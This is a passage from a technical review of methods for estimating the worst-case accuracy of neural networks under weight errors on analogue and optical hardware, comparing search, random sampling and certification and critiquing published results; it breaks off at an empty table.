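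The published settings are hard to interpret. The values of c for the six networks range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³. LeNet's is 10⁻³, at least 10,000 times any value in the plot for the same network. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so the surrogate may have been a total in one place and an average in the other. The meaning of "iteration" is also unclear. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has 20 iterations and a learning rate of 0.0001. The optimiser, Adam, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 20 steps would produce errors of about 0.002, far short of 0.03. An iteration must be a whole pass through the data, which includes many steps.

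### The fast version and the ConvNet result

F-LWC, which Yan and colleagues added in the journal paper, avoids the search for c. It starts with no error and moves each weight by a small fixed step in the harmful direction, recomputing the directions after every step, until the largest error reaches the bound. With a bound of 0.03 and a step of 0.003, this takes ten steps. Apart from the surrogate, it is very similar to weight PGD. It takes about half as long as LWC, and the two methods give these worst-case accuracies at a bound of 0.03:

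| Network and data | LWC (%) | F-LWC (%) | Lower of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.35 | 11.31 | 7.35 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.27 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 2.03 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On ConvNet, F-LWC found a more harmful error than LWC, the slower method it approximates. Yan and colleagues explain that LWC needs considerable tuning, so the values from 2022 "may not represent the optimal outcome", whereas F-LWC needs very little. They kept 4.27 for consistency with the earlier paper. Their explanation is plausible because LWC depends heavily on c, but it applies equally to the other networks. If LWC was badly tuned for one of the four results, the LeNet figure may also be too high.

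The journal paper also says that its final results come from LWC because it is more precise. But its comparison of training methods gives 1.51 per cent for an ordinarily trained ConvNet at an error level of 0.30, which is exactly the F-LWC figure. Either that comparison used F-LWC or a better-tuned LWC reached the same value.

The difference on LeNet is less clear because the result also depends on the training run. Across three LeNets trained from different starting points, the LWC result had a standard deviation of 3.70 points, nearly as large as the 3.96-point gap between the two searches. For ConvNet, the standard deviation was 0.33 points and the gap was 2.76 points. Evaluators comparing searches should therefore run them on the same trained network and report each network separately, because averaging hides each network's worst case.

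### What a search result proves

The minimum accuracy cannot be higher than A(e) for any error e in the error set. Every search result is therefore an upper limit on the absolute worst-case accuracy, and the lowest result from any method is the best limit available. ConvNet's true minimum is at most 1.51 per cent, but the search does not show how much lower it might be.

A result of zero is the exception, because accuracy cannot fall any lower. If a search finds an allowed error that makes the network misclassify every test image, it has found the true minimum. This holds for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, as long as the errors stayed within the bound.

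A search can show that a network is fragile, but it is poor evidence that the network is robust, because it may miss the worst error. A single allowed error that reduces LeNet's accuracy to 7.35 per cent proves that the network is fragile, however crude the method that found it. After adversarial weight training, the lowest accuracy LWC found for LeNet was 98.26 per cent, which could mean that no harmful error exists or that LWC failed to find it. The training used the same search to choose its errors, so it may have made the network resistant to that search in particular. The tolerable bounds in the 2022 paper have the same weakness, because a better search could only reduce them.

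### Problems in the printed algorithms

Neither of the two papers by Yan and colleagues links to any code, so anyone who wants to repeat the searches has to work from the printed descriptions. In the preprints of both papers, the surrogate they chose is

max{highest score of any other class − score of the correct class, 0}

This appears to have the wrong sign. It is zero for an image that the network classifies correctly and positive for one that it misclassifies, so minimising it, as both papers specify, would correct mistakes instead of causing them. An undamaged LeNet misclassifies 88 of the 10,000 test images. Only those 88 would influence the search, which would return a "worst case" accuracy of 99.12 per cent or slightly more.

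The published accuracies near zero show that the program did not use the formula as printed. Most likely it used the same formula with the two terms exchanged, so the mistake is probably in the write-up and not in the experiments. It may come from Carlini and Wagner (2017), a paper on altered images that the journal paper cites. The formula there has the same form, but t is the wrong class that an attacker wants the network to choose, so minimising it does make the network misclassify. In the worst-case papers t is the correct class, so the sign should have been reversed.

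The journal version is inconsistent. It lists seven possible surrogates, with the opposite signs from the 2022 list. The change corrects the second, which is now max{margin, 0}, but Yan and colleagues still choose the old formula. It also reverses the first, which uses cross-entropy and had the correct sign in 2022. Both papers require the surrogate to be zero or more when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. No formula of the form max{…, 0} can meet this condition, because it is never negative. The corrected formula would work if the condition instead required a positive value exactly when the network is right.

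The pseudocode for F-LWC also disagrees with its description. In the description, the number of steps is the bound divided by the step size. The pseudocode instead makes that many passes through the training data, takes a step after every mini-batch (a small group of images processed together), and never corrects a weight that has moved beyond the bound. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, mini-batches of 100, a step size of 0.001 and a bound of 0.03, the loop makes 30 passes of 500 steps each. A weight whose gradient always had the same sign would move by 15, which is 500 times the bound. Even if the signs were random, it would typically move by about 0.12, or four times the bound.

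There are at least three ways to repair this, and each gives a different search:

- Add up the gradients over all mini-batches and take one step per pass. The errors then reach the bound exactly at the end, as the text describes.
- Keep the step after every mini-batch, but set any weight that has gone too far back to its limit, as in weight PGD.
- Stop as soon as the largest error reaches the bound. In the example this could happen after 30 mini-batches, when the search has seen only 3,000 images.

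The ConvNet comparison depends on whether the search kept every weight's error within 0.03. Yan and colleagues say that the errors stay strictly within the bound, and that a lower accuracy therefore indicates a better evaluation. If the program did let some errors exceed 0.03, the 1.51 per cent accuracy would come from larger errors than the 4.27 per cent, and would not show that LWC had missed a worse case within the bound. There is no sign that this happened, but readers cannot check. Reporting the largest error on any weight at the end of the search would have been enough to rule it out.

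### Other settings that change the result

A search that takes one step of 0.03 puts every weight at its limit, but it uses only the directions that were harmful in the undamaged network. These directions change as the errors grow, and a search with smaller steps can follow them. On ConvNet, Yan and colleagues found that larger steps saved time but made the estimate less accurate.

The worst error found also depends on the starting point and the type of search. Roy and colleagues combined several methods on their simulated optical processors, including gradient searches from eight starting points. For most networks trained on randomly varied tolerances, 30 signed-gradient steps were the strongest single method and reached at least 97 per cent of the highest error found by any method. For networks trained without that variation, the strongest method in 13 of 20 cases was switching one tolerance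 at a time between its two extremes. Using either method alone would have underestimated the worst case for some of the networks. Trying several methods is easy with 32 tolerances, but for ResNet-18, a single round of testing the weights one at a time would take 11 million evaluations.

Quantisation also causes a problem, because rounding to a fixed set of levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, just as accuracy does. LeNet and ConvNet use 4 bits for weights and layer inputs, and the larger networks use 8. Programs commonly round when computing the output and ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, but neither paper describes how it handled this.

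The order of operations matters even more. The error arises in the memory device, so the program must round the weight before adding the error. Each step of a 4-bit weight is 0.067 of full scale. If the program added the error first, rounding would remove any error smaller than half a step, or 0.033. With a bound of 0.03 of full scale, every allowed error would disappear and the network would look perfectly robust.

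ResNet-18 also contains batch-normalisation layers, which adjust their inputs to a standard mean and spread. During training they calculate this adjustment from the current mini-batch, and after training they apply fixed values. If they were left in training mode during the search, they would correct part of the damage.

Finally, the evaluator has to decide which images to use in the search. The 2022 paper seeks the worst error on an evaluation set, while the F-LWC pseudocode uses the training set. Either choice gives a valid upper limit on worst-case test accuracy if the final accuracy is measured on the test set. But a search on the test images can tailor the error to them, and with millions of errors to adjust and only 10,000 images, the effect could be large. An error that makes the network misclassify every test image might leave it with some accuracy on new ones. The evaluator should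 search on the test set to find the minimum of A(e) on that set, but it is better to search on one set and score on another to learn how a bad chip would perform in use.

Roy and colleagues chose each device by its error on 64 samples and reported its error on the rest. In 3 of 120 models, a device they had not chosen had a larger error on the reported samples.

### Interval arithmetic

Certification calculates a range that is certain to contain the network's output for every allowed error, including errors that no search has tried.

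A neuron with two inputs, both equal to 1, and weights of 0.4 and −0.3 has an output of 0.10. If the error on each weight is at most 0.03, the output lies between 0.04 and 0.16, so it is positive on every chip within the bound. If the bound is 0.06, the range is −0.02 to 0.22, which includes negative values. The range is exact for a single neuron, and an error of −0.06 on both weights produces an output of −0.02.

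Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation layer by layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the standard rule for uncertain inputs, which describes each interval by its centre μ and radius r. A layer with weights W multiplies the centres by W and the radii by the absolute values of W. If the weights are also uncertain by up to ε, each neuron's radius becomes

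sum over its inputs of |w| × r + ε × (|μ| + r)

Suppose a neuron has 400 inputs, all exactly 0.5, and a normal output of 1. With ε = 0.03 its radius is 0.03 × 400 × 0.5 = 6, so its output lies between −5 and 7. A ReLU turns this into 0 to 7, with a centre and a radius of 3.5. If 120 such neurons feed the next layer through weights of size 0.05, the radius there is

120 × (0.05 × 3.5 + 0.03 × 7) = 46

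After two layers, the interval is far wider than any normal signal, and it can no longer show which class has the highest score.

The intervals are this wide partly because the errors can do great damage, and partly because interval arithmetic treats each interval as if it were independent of the others. Suppose the first neuron's output h lies between 0.04 and 0.16 and feeds two classes whose scores are h + 0.05 and h. The first class always wins by 0.05. Interval arithmetic gives 0.09 to 0.21 for the first score and 0.04 to 0.16 for the second. Because these ranges overlap, it cannot prove that the first class wins.

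### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by keeping track of how each output depends on the uncertain quantities. It replaces each curved or bent function in the network with two straight lines, one above it and one below. For a ReLU whose input y lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the lines are

lower: u × y/(u − l)  upper: u × (y − l)/(u − l)

For the neuron with a range of −0.02 to 0.22, both lines have a slope of 0.92, and the upper one is 0.018 above the lower one. If a neuron's range does not include zero, the ReLU is a straight line over that range and the method loses no precision there. Combining the lines layer by layer gives two linear functions of the weight errors for each class's score, one below it and one above it. The extreme values of a linear function within a bound are easy to calculate.

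Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, adapted this method from altered images to weight errors. For each image, they look for the largest bound on the weight errors at which the lowest possible score of the correct class is still above the highest possible score of every other class. Finding these two scores separately loses some of the method's benefit, and would fail on the example with h + 0.05 and h. Subtracting the two linear functions first and then minimizing the difference would succeed.

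Weng and colleagues' main theorem covers errors in one layer. Errors in several layers are harder to handle, because a later layer then multiplies an uncertain weight by an uncertain input, and the product is not a linear function of the errors. For example, a weight of 0.5 ± 0.03 times an input between 0.04 and 0.16 gives a product between 0.019 and 0.085. Weng and colleagues use linear relaxation up to the second uncertain layer and interval arithmetic from there on. Their printed formula for the lower limit at that layer appears to have a sign error. For the neuron with two unit inputs and a bound of 0.03, it gives a lower limit of 0.16 instead of 0.04. Their code is public, so readers can check whether it has the same error.

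Current verifiers build on the same technique. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual combination, in which interval propagation finds a range for every neuron and linear relaxation then works backwards from the output. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes linear relaxation as the basis of the state of the art. Newer methods use gradients to find the slope of the lower line that gives the tightest result, rather than fixing the slope in advance. They also run efficiently on graphics processors.

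Both papers deal with uncertain inputs. *Closing the Loop* notes that the bounds are exact in the layers that only multiply and add, so only the non-linear functions between them make the bounds loose. This no longer holds when weights are uncertain in more than one layer. *Position* (2025) adds that these methods depend on training the network to have tight bounds, which an ordinarily trained network does not have.

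Tsai and colleagues derived a simpler limit, a formula that covers errors in all layers at once. Errors in the last layer can reduce the difference between two classes' scores by at most twice the bound on each error times the sum of that layer's inputs. Their digit classifier has 32 neurons before the last layer. If each has an output of 1 and the bound is 0.01, the difference can shrink by at most 0.64, so errors in the last layer cannot change the class of an image with a margin above 0.64. Errors in earlier layers add terms to the formula, and every later layer can multiply them. Tsai and colleagues conclude that training can cope only with small errors.

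### Exact answers for bit flips

If a relaxation fails to prove that an image is safe, the network may be fragile or the range may just be too wide. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) adds a stage to resolve this for digital memory. Its tool, BFAVerifier, first uses symbols to represent the weights an attacker might change and calculates what the network could then output. If this does not prove the network safe, the tool translates the question into a mixed-integer linear programme, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. A general-purpose solver can answer it exactly, given enough time. The result is either a proof that no attack of the specified kind exists or a list of all the vulnerable weights.

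When only one bit flips, an evaluator could often test every possible flip, which is simpler than proving a limit. A network with 100,000 8-bit weights has 800,000 possible single flips. It has about 320 billion possible pairs of flips, so a proof becomes much more attractive when two bits flip.

The exact method works for analogue errors only if they are confined to one layer. The inputs to that layer are then fixed, and everything up to the next ReLU is linear in the errors, as the solver requires. When two or more layers have errors, uncertain weights multiply uncertain inputs, and these products do not fit a linear programme. This is the case after write-verify, which leaves errors in every layer.

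### One image at a time

Certification methods usually consider each image separately. This suits altered images, because an attacker can alter each one differently. But a chip has the same weight errors for every image, so separate proofs test a stricter condition than necessary by allowing different errors for each image.

They still give a valid limit. If the network classifies 60 of 100 images correctly under every allowed error, it classifies at least those 60 correctly on any given chip. The certified share can therefore never exceed the absolute worst-case accuracy:

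share of images that no allowed error can change ≤ minimum of A(e)

The two sides can differ widely. In the earlier example of ten images and ten errors, the left side is zero and the right side is 90 per cent. Loose intervals do not cause this gap, so even a perfect verifier would report zero.

Closing the gap requires a proof that considers several images together. For two images, the verifier could try to show that no single error makes the network misclassify both. If it succeeded for 50 separate pairs, the network would classify at least 50 of those 100 images correctly on every chip, even if no image was safe individually. If errors affect only one layer, a mixed-integer programme could in principle apply the same errors to all the images and minimise the number classified correctly. This would give the absolute minimum itself, but the programme would need a copy of the network for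 every image.

### How large the certified bounds are

The certified bounds of Weng and colleagues are small, except in the last layer. Their main results are for fully connected networks with up to ten layers, and an appendix adds results for ImageNet. For each of the last four layers of a ten-layer network, the table gives the certified bound and the largest weight change in an attack on that layer. The attack forces mistakes on chosen images and tries to leave the rest unaffected.

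| Layer | Certified, MNIST | Attack, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 | Attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |

The highest certified bound in these results is 0.035, for the last layer of a network that reads house numbers. In the last layer on MNIST, the attack is about nine times the certified bound, so the true tolerance is known fairly well. In layer 7, it is 21,000 times the bound. Between layers 10 and 7, the certified bound falls by a factor of about 4,000, while the attack size falls by less than half. Weng and colleagues attribute the decline in the bound to the relaxation, which loosens with every layer between the error and the output. They also take the decline as a sign that earlier layers are more vulnerable, but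 the attack sizes support this only weakly.

On MNIST, each layer back from the output reduces the certified bound by a factor of 11 to 28. If the six remaining layers each reduced it 12-fold, the bound for the first layer would be below 10⁻¹². Neither of Yan and colleagues' worst-case papers includes a certified bound. For the ordinarily trained ConvNet at an error bound of 0.03, even a perfect certificate could guarantee no more than 1.51 per cent accuracy.

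## What sampling and search cost

Because these certificates are so weak, an evaluator's practical options are to use computer time to draw more random chips or to search longer for a harmful error. In 2022 Yan and colleagues timed both approaches by running 100,000 random draws, the modified weight PGD and LWC on six combinations of network and dataset, with a bound of 0.03 on every weight.

| Network and data | Accuracy without error (%) | Lowest of 100,000 draws (%) | Weight PGD (%) | LWC (%) | Draws (min) | Weight PGD (min) | LWC (min) |
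|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.12 | 97.34 | 13.44 | 7.35 | 900 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31 | 60.12 | 10.00 | 4.27 | 2,700 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14 | 88.77 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 5,400 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23 | 25.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 14,400 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75 | 43.98 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 231,000 | 1,980 | 2,880 |
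| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59 | 66.43 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 313,800 | 2,530 | 3,820 |

The sampling times for the two ImageNet networks add up to 378 days, compared with less than five days for LWC. Yan and colleagues used Titan XP graphics processors but do not say how many, or whether they added together the minutes each one ran. The sampling times in hours are 15, 45, 90, 240, 3,850 and 5,230. These look like rounded values or extrapolations from shorter runs.

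### Converting minutes into draws

Minutes depend on the graphics processor, so a better unit is the time that one random draw takes on the same machine. For LeNet the conversion is

time per draw = 900 minutes / 100,000 = 0.009 minutes (0.54 seconds)

LWC = 5.5 / 0.009 = 611 draws

The next table repeats this for all six networks. Its last column shows LWC's time divided by the number of iterations that Yan and colleagues list for each network.

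| Network and data | Seconds per draw | Weight PGD, in draws | LWC, in draws | LWC iterations | Draws per LWC iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.54 | 367 | 611 | 500 | 1.2 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.62 | 156 | 222 | 100 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.24 | 246 | 370 | 20 | 18.5 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 8.64 | 278 | 417 | 20 | 20.8 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 139 | 857 | 1,247 | 10 | 125 |
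| VGG-16, ImageNet | 188 | 806 | 1,217 | 10 | 122 |

LWC's reported time is therefore enough for 222 to 1,247 random draws, depending on the network. Random sampling ran 80 to 450 times as long as LWC, yet the lowest accuracies it found were much higher than LWC's.

A comparison at equal budgets would need the lowest accuracy in the first 611 LeNet draws, the first 222 ConvNet draws and so on. Yan and colleagues do not report these figures, but we can estimate their range. The 611 LeNet draws are part of the full 100,000, so their minimum cannot be below the full set's minimum of 97.34 per cent, and it is unlikely to be above the error-free accuracy of 99.12 per cent. For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, the same reasoning gives a much wider range, from 25.33 to about 65 per cent. In every case, LWC's result is far below the range. Sampling had the larger budget and LWC still found lower accuracies,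 so the unequal budgets are not a serious flaw.

The conversion matters more when comparing one search with another. LWC took 43 to 67 per cent longer than weight PGD, so part of its advantage could come from the extra time. The extra time is unlikely to explain much, because weight PGD stopped exactly at chance level on five of the six networks, but a run of equal length would have settled the question.

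### What the minutes include

The reported LWC times may leave out much of the computation. In the journal paper, Yan and colleagues write that LWC's repeated trials to set c cause "considerable time overhead", but neither paper states whether these times cover all the trials or only the last one.

The last column of the table allows a rough check of whether the 5.5 minutes for LeNet cover repeated trials. An LWC iteration consists of a forward pass, which computes the network's outputs, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient and usually takes about twice as long. On the same images, an iteration should therefore take about as long as three draws. For LeNet, it takes only as long as 1.2 draws, perhaps because loading the images takes most of the time with such a small network. The 5.5 minutes are therefore unlikely to cover repeated trials. If they covered ten, an iteration would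 take an eighth of the time that the same machine needs just to classify the test images.

The timings for the larger networks are harder to interpret. An iteration of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 takes as long as 18.5 draws, which is consistent with six trials on the 10,000 test images but almost as consistent with a single trial on the 50,000 training images. On ImageNet, one pass through the 1.28 million training images would account for about 77 of the 125 draws. The minutes probably do not measure the same thing in every row.

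LWC would still be faster than random sampling if the time for every trial of c were counted. Trying ten values of c would take the same time as 2,200 to 12,500 draws, at most an eighth of the 100,000. On the ImageNet ResNet-18, where the search is slowest relative to a draw, 80 trials would take as long as all 100,000 draws.

### F-LWC and the time trade-off

F-LWC, the version that needs no c, took 2.1 minutes on LeNet, 3.0 on ConvNet, 9.5 on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and 28.7 on ResNet-18 with Tiny ImageNet. It was 2.0 to 2.6 times as fast as LWC and took only as long as 111 to 233 draws.

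F-LWC was meant to speed up LWC by avoiding all the repeated trials, so a factor of two is surprisingly small. If LWC's six minutes on ConvNet covered ten trials, one trial would take 0.6 minutes, and F-LWC would take five times as long as a single LWC trial. More likely, the six minutes cover one trial. F-LWC would then be faster by a factor of about twice the number of trials that LWC needs.

F-LWC can also use a larger step to run faster, with some loss of accuracy. A step five times as large makes the search about five times as fast. Yan and colleagues report that F-LWC can run ten times as fast as LWC with "reasonable" precision. On ConvNet, that is about 0.6 minutes, or the time taken by 22 draws. They plot the accuracy found on ConvNet against running times of up to three minutes, and conclude that even the short runs give a fairly accurate estimate.

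An evaluator can use such a curve to decide when to stop searching. If an application needs 80 per cent accuracy and a half-minute run finds a case with 20 per cent, a longer run is unnecessary. If the short run finds nothing below 80 per cent, the evaluator should try smaller steps. A curve that has levelled off suggests that running the same search for longer would find little more, but another search may still find a lower accuracy, as LWC did on LeNet.

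Speed matters most when evaluators repeat the search. Comparing 50 training settings for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet would take 24 hours with F-LWC and 50 hours with LWC, even if LWC needed only one value of c per setting. Yan and colleagues developed F-LWC for this purpose and used it to tune the training methods in the journal paper.

### The same comparison on simulated optical hardware

Roy and colleagues designed their October 2026 study to measure the gap between random testing and search, and it includes the equal-budget comparison that the 2022 paper lacks. They test neural operators, which predict the solution of a physical equation, such as the pressure of a fluid flowing through porous rock. Simulated optical processors, with the 32 tolerances described earlier, carry out part of the calculation.

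One study trained 120 models, using four physical problems, six training methods and five random starting points. For each model, it drew 1,000 random devices and also ran several searches for the device with the largest error. Search found a worse device than random sampling did for every model. The largest error found by search was 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest error in the random sample, with a median of 1.63.

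In this first comparison the search had the larger budget, the reverse of the 2022 study. It made 16,256 evaluations per model, each of which scored one device on 64 samples:

| Method | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Differential evolution, which combines and alters the worst devices found so far | 9,984 |
| CMA-ES, which learns from each batch of devices where to draw the next | 4,800 |
| Switching one tolerance at a time between its extremes | 1,024 |
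| Signed-gradient search from eight starting points | 248 |
| Random devices with every tolerance at one of its extremes | 200 |

Roy and colleagues then gave random sampling as many evaluations as the search, 16,256, on 24 of the models. The error found by search was still 1.21 to 2.26 times the error of the device that sampling selected. Increasing the number of draws from 1,000 to 16,256 had little effect, changing the sampled error by a factor of between 0.97 and 1.14. The factor can be below 1 because they chose each device on one set of samples and scored it on another. With 100,000 draws, which they tried on one model for each problem, the ratio of searched to sampled error was still 1.45 to 2.12.

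For many of the models, most of the search's 16,256 evaluations were unnecessary. The 30-step signed-gradient search used only 31 of them and was the strongest single method for most networks trained on randomly varied tolerances. Thirty of the 31 also needed a gradient, so they took perhaps as long as 90 ordinary evaluations. For models trained this way, the worst of 1,000 random devices reached only 42 to 71 per cent of the highest error.

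The gap narrowed considerably when Roy and colleagues sampled only devices with every tolerance at one of its two extremes. The ratio fell to between 1.00 and 1.90, and in 8 of the 24 models the error found by sampling was within 10 per cent of the error found by search. Sampling only the extremes would help much less with thousands of weights. In the earlier unit with 10,000 inputs, setting every error to +0.03 or −0.03 at random would raise the largest shift in 100,000 draws from 7.5 to about 13, while the largest possible shift is 300.

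The study supports the main conclusion from compute-in-memory chips that search finds worse devices than random sampling does, both with the same budget and when sampling has six times as much. It does not show a similar collapse, however. The gap was roughly a factor of two, whereas LeNet's worst misclassification rate was 2.66 per cent in the random draws and 92.65 per cent with LWC. A smaller gap is to be expected with 32 tolerances instead of about 100,000 weights. The measures also differ, since a misclassification rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the relative error of a predicted pressure has no upper limit.

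A factor of two can still change a decision. For a model of a heat exchanger, Roy and colleagues used 7,000 evaluations to search for the device with the largest error in mean pressure. In 11 of 39 models, the device they found had an error above 1 per cent, although none of the 1,000 random devices did.

All of this hardware is simulated, and the tolerances are representative values, not measurements from a real processor. The true worst-case error may also be much higher than the highest error found by searching. Roy and colleagues tried to prove an upper limit on the error for two models. Their limit came within 9 per cent of the highest error found, but only after they shrank the tolerances to 0.5 per cent of their stated size or less. At full size, the proven limit was at least 600 million times the highest error found.

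### Counting gradient queries

Researchers have compared far more search methods for altering images to fool networks than for altering weights, and unequal budgets have caused the same trouble there. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 image attacks under one set of rules.

Each attack may make at most 2,000 queries per image, with each forward pass and each backward pass counting as one query. The benchmark program counts the queries itself and halts any attack that exceeds the limit. Limiting iterations instead would be less fair, because some attacks make several queries per iteration, restart from new points or tune their settings as they run. When an attack ends, the program keeps the best altered image it found, whereas many published implementations return the last one.

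The ranking uses a score called optimality. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. These changes define an ideal attack, and an attack that matches it on every image scores 100 per cent. The score covers all sizes of change, so it does not depend on a chosen bound. No attack reached 100 per cent, which suggests that a thorough evaluation should combine several attacks.

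LWC's formula resembles that of the Carlini–Wagner attack, and both have a constant c that balances damage against the size of the change. Most implementations of the Carlini–Wagner attack allow 10,000 steps for each of several values of c. Cinà and colleagues required the whole procedure, including the search for c, to fit within the 2,000 queries. This rule applies directly to LWC, which used 500 iterations on LeNet. If each iteration was one forward and one backward pass through the test set, a limit of 2,000 passes would allow only two values of c.

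Under a fixed query budget, small differences between implementations of an attack can have a large effect on its score. APGD scored 90.9 per cent in its original version and about 26 per cent in another library, which used up its queries by restarting from five random points instead of one. In another comparison, on ImageNet, the original scored 39.1 per cent and a different implementation scored 97 per cent. The original used cross-entropy as its surrogate, while the other used a measure based on the difference between class scores. The same kind of difference separates weight PGD from LWC.

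An attack's running time cannot be inferred from its query count, so Cinà and colleagues report both. In one of the ImageNet tests, APGD made 693 forward passes in 1,086 seconds, while a competing attack with a similar score made 999 in 339 seconds.

An attack on images finds a separate alteration for each image, so the natural unit is queries per image. A search for weight errors needs one error for the whole test set, so a query should mean a pass through the whole set, and a search that uses mini-batches should add up the images it processes. Keeping the best result also takes more computation in a weight search, because mini-batch scores show only how the current error affects those images. The evaluator needs a forward pass over the whole test set to measure each candidate's accuracy.

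The optimality score can be extended to several bounds with little change. An evaluator could run every search at each bound, take the lowest accuracy any of them finds there, and measure how far above it each method's result is. A method that does well at 0.03 but misses harmful errors at 0.005 would then get a worse score, although a comparison at 0.03 alone would rank it first.

### Which question the budget should answer

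Sampling often takes less time than search to estimate how often an outcome occurs. The next table uses the 2022 times for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the sample sizes worked out earlier.

| What the evaluator wants | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, or a cautious lower limit on the 1st percentile | About 300 draws | 16 minutes |
| 1st percentile with a 95 per cent interval | 10,000 draws | 9 hours |
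| Evidence for the level D allowance in ISO 26262 | 31,500 draws without a failure | 28 hours |
| A harmful error within the bound | F-LWC | 9.5 minutes |
| The same, with the slower search | LWC, possibly one value of c | 20 minutes |

Computing a conservative bound on the 1st percentile of accuracy for ResNet-18 on ImageNet would take about 12 hours, a quarter of the time reported for LWC. A search cannot produce this bound, because the probability of the harmful error it finds is unknown.

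Draws are also easy to run in parallel because they are independent, so 50 processors finish almost 50 times as fast as one, whereas each step of a gradient search depends on the one before. Sampling also takes less computation if the evaluator only needs to know whether a chip's accuracy falls below some threshold. A chip with 95 per cent accuracy will score within about two points of that on 1,000 images, so if the threshold is 80 per cent, only chips that score below about 85 per cent need the full test set of 10,000.

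Search is a better use of the budget than random sampling when the question is about every chip within an error bound. For example, a designer choosing a write-verify tolerance can reject a value as soon as a search finds one permitted error that ruins the network. More random draws would add little, as they did in the optical study when the number rose from 1,000 to 16,256. If a search finds no harmful error, trying a different kind of search is more informative than drawing thousands of random chips.

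Some detailed circuit simulators cannot compute gradients. With 32 tolerances, a search can work without them. In 1,200 evaluations, CMA-ES reached 73 to 90 per cent of the highest error for the models that Roy and colleagues trained on varied tolerances. With 11 million weights, estimating a single gradient by changing one weight at a time would take more than a year at 3.24 seconds per evaluation. Sampling is then the obvious choice, but the evaluator can also search more quickly by looking for the harmful error in a simplified model that has gradients, then scoring that one error in the detailed simulator. The resulting accuracy is a valid upper limit on worst-case accuracy in the detailed simulator, however crude the simplified model was.

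Roy and colleagues also searched in a simulator without converters or detection noise, then tested the resulting device in a simulator that included both, with new random fabrication errors. In 116 of 120 models, the device's average error was still at least as large as that of the worst of 200 random devices.

Sampling real chips includes whatever correlations and defects the factory produced, which no simulation can match. Reprogramming one chip many times is an easier but partial substitute. At the rate estimated for NeuRRAM, programming the ResNet-20 300 times would take about two and a half hours, but this would sample only the variation between programming attempts, not the differences between chips.

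An evaluator can also program the altered weights found by search into the hardware and measure the accuracy there. Write-verify adds its own error, which could push some weights beyond the bound, so the evaluator has to read the conductances back and check them before treating the measured accuracy as a worst case within the bound.

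## Why there are no standard baselines

A baseline is the result that a new method has to beat, and the comparison is fair only if both results come from the same conditions. Research on worst-case accuracy has no common baseline. In each study, the researchers train their own networks, choose which errors to test and reimplement the competing methods. The results for one of the few baselines that appear in two papers differ by as much as 63 percentage points, although the same researchers wrote both papers.

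### What a baseline has to fix

A comparison of two methods requires the same trained weights, error set and evaluation method. A comparison of training methods also requires equal effort in tuning each one, because a well-tuned method will usually beat a poorly tuned one even if its idea is no better.

Studies identify their networks by name, so it is easy to overlook that the trained weights can differ. ConvNet is an architecture that Yan and colleagues took from NeuroSim, a simulator for compute-in-memory chips, and anyone who trains it gets different weights. Its accuracy without hardware error is 85.31 per cent in one part of the 2022 paper, 86.47 in another and 85.93 in the journal paper. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has 8-bit weights in the 2022 paper and 6-bit weights in the percentile paper, so each weight needs four 2-bit devices in the first and three in the second. Neither worst-case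 paper links to its code, and other researchers have to train their own copies.

The table lists the group's three main studies by the methods they introduced and shows what each study held fixed. TRICE trains a network with right-censored noise, and A-TRICE adds adversarial training.

| | LWC (2022) | TRICE (July 2023) | A-TRICE (December 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Own networks | Own networks | Own networks |
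| Error set | Every weight within 0.03, with some smaller bounds | Gaussian device errors, σ up to 0.40 | Bounds up to 0.04, but one table gives a device deviation |
| Evaluation | LWC search | 1st percentile of 10,000 draws | LWC or F-LWC search |
| Tuning of training methods | Not described | Searched for TRICE, preset for Gaussian noise | F-LWC used to tune every method |

A reader can compare methods within a column with some confidence, but no row is the same all the way across.

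In their 2022 paper, Yan and colleagues found no existing method for this problem apart from random sampling, so they adapted weight PGD, which Tsai and colleagues had designed as an attack, as a baseline. This was reasonable, but it meant that they decided how the only serious competitor to their own new search would run. They don't list their changes, so another group that reports beating "weight PGD" may have beaten a different program.

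### A baseline that changed by 63 points

Noise-injection training is the obvious baseline for any new training method, because it is simple and widely used. Yan and colleagues measured its worst-case accuracy in 2022 at a bound of 0.03, and printed the results again in the journal paper of December 2023. The results for ordinary and adversarial training are identical in the two papers, but the results for noise injection differ.

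| Network and data | Ordinary training (%) | Noise injection, 2022 (%) | Noise injection, 2023 (%) | Adversarial weight training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
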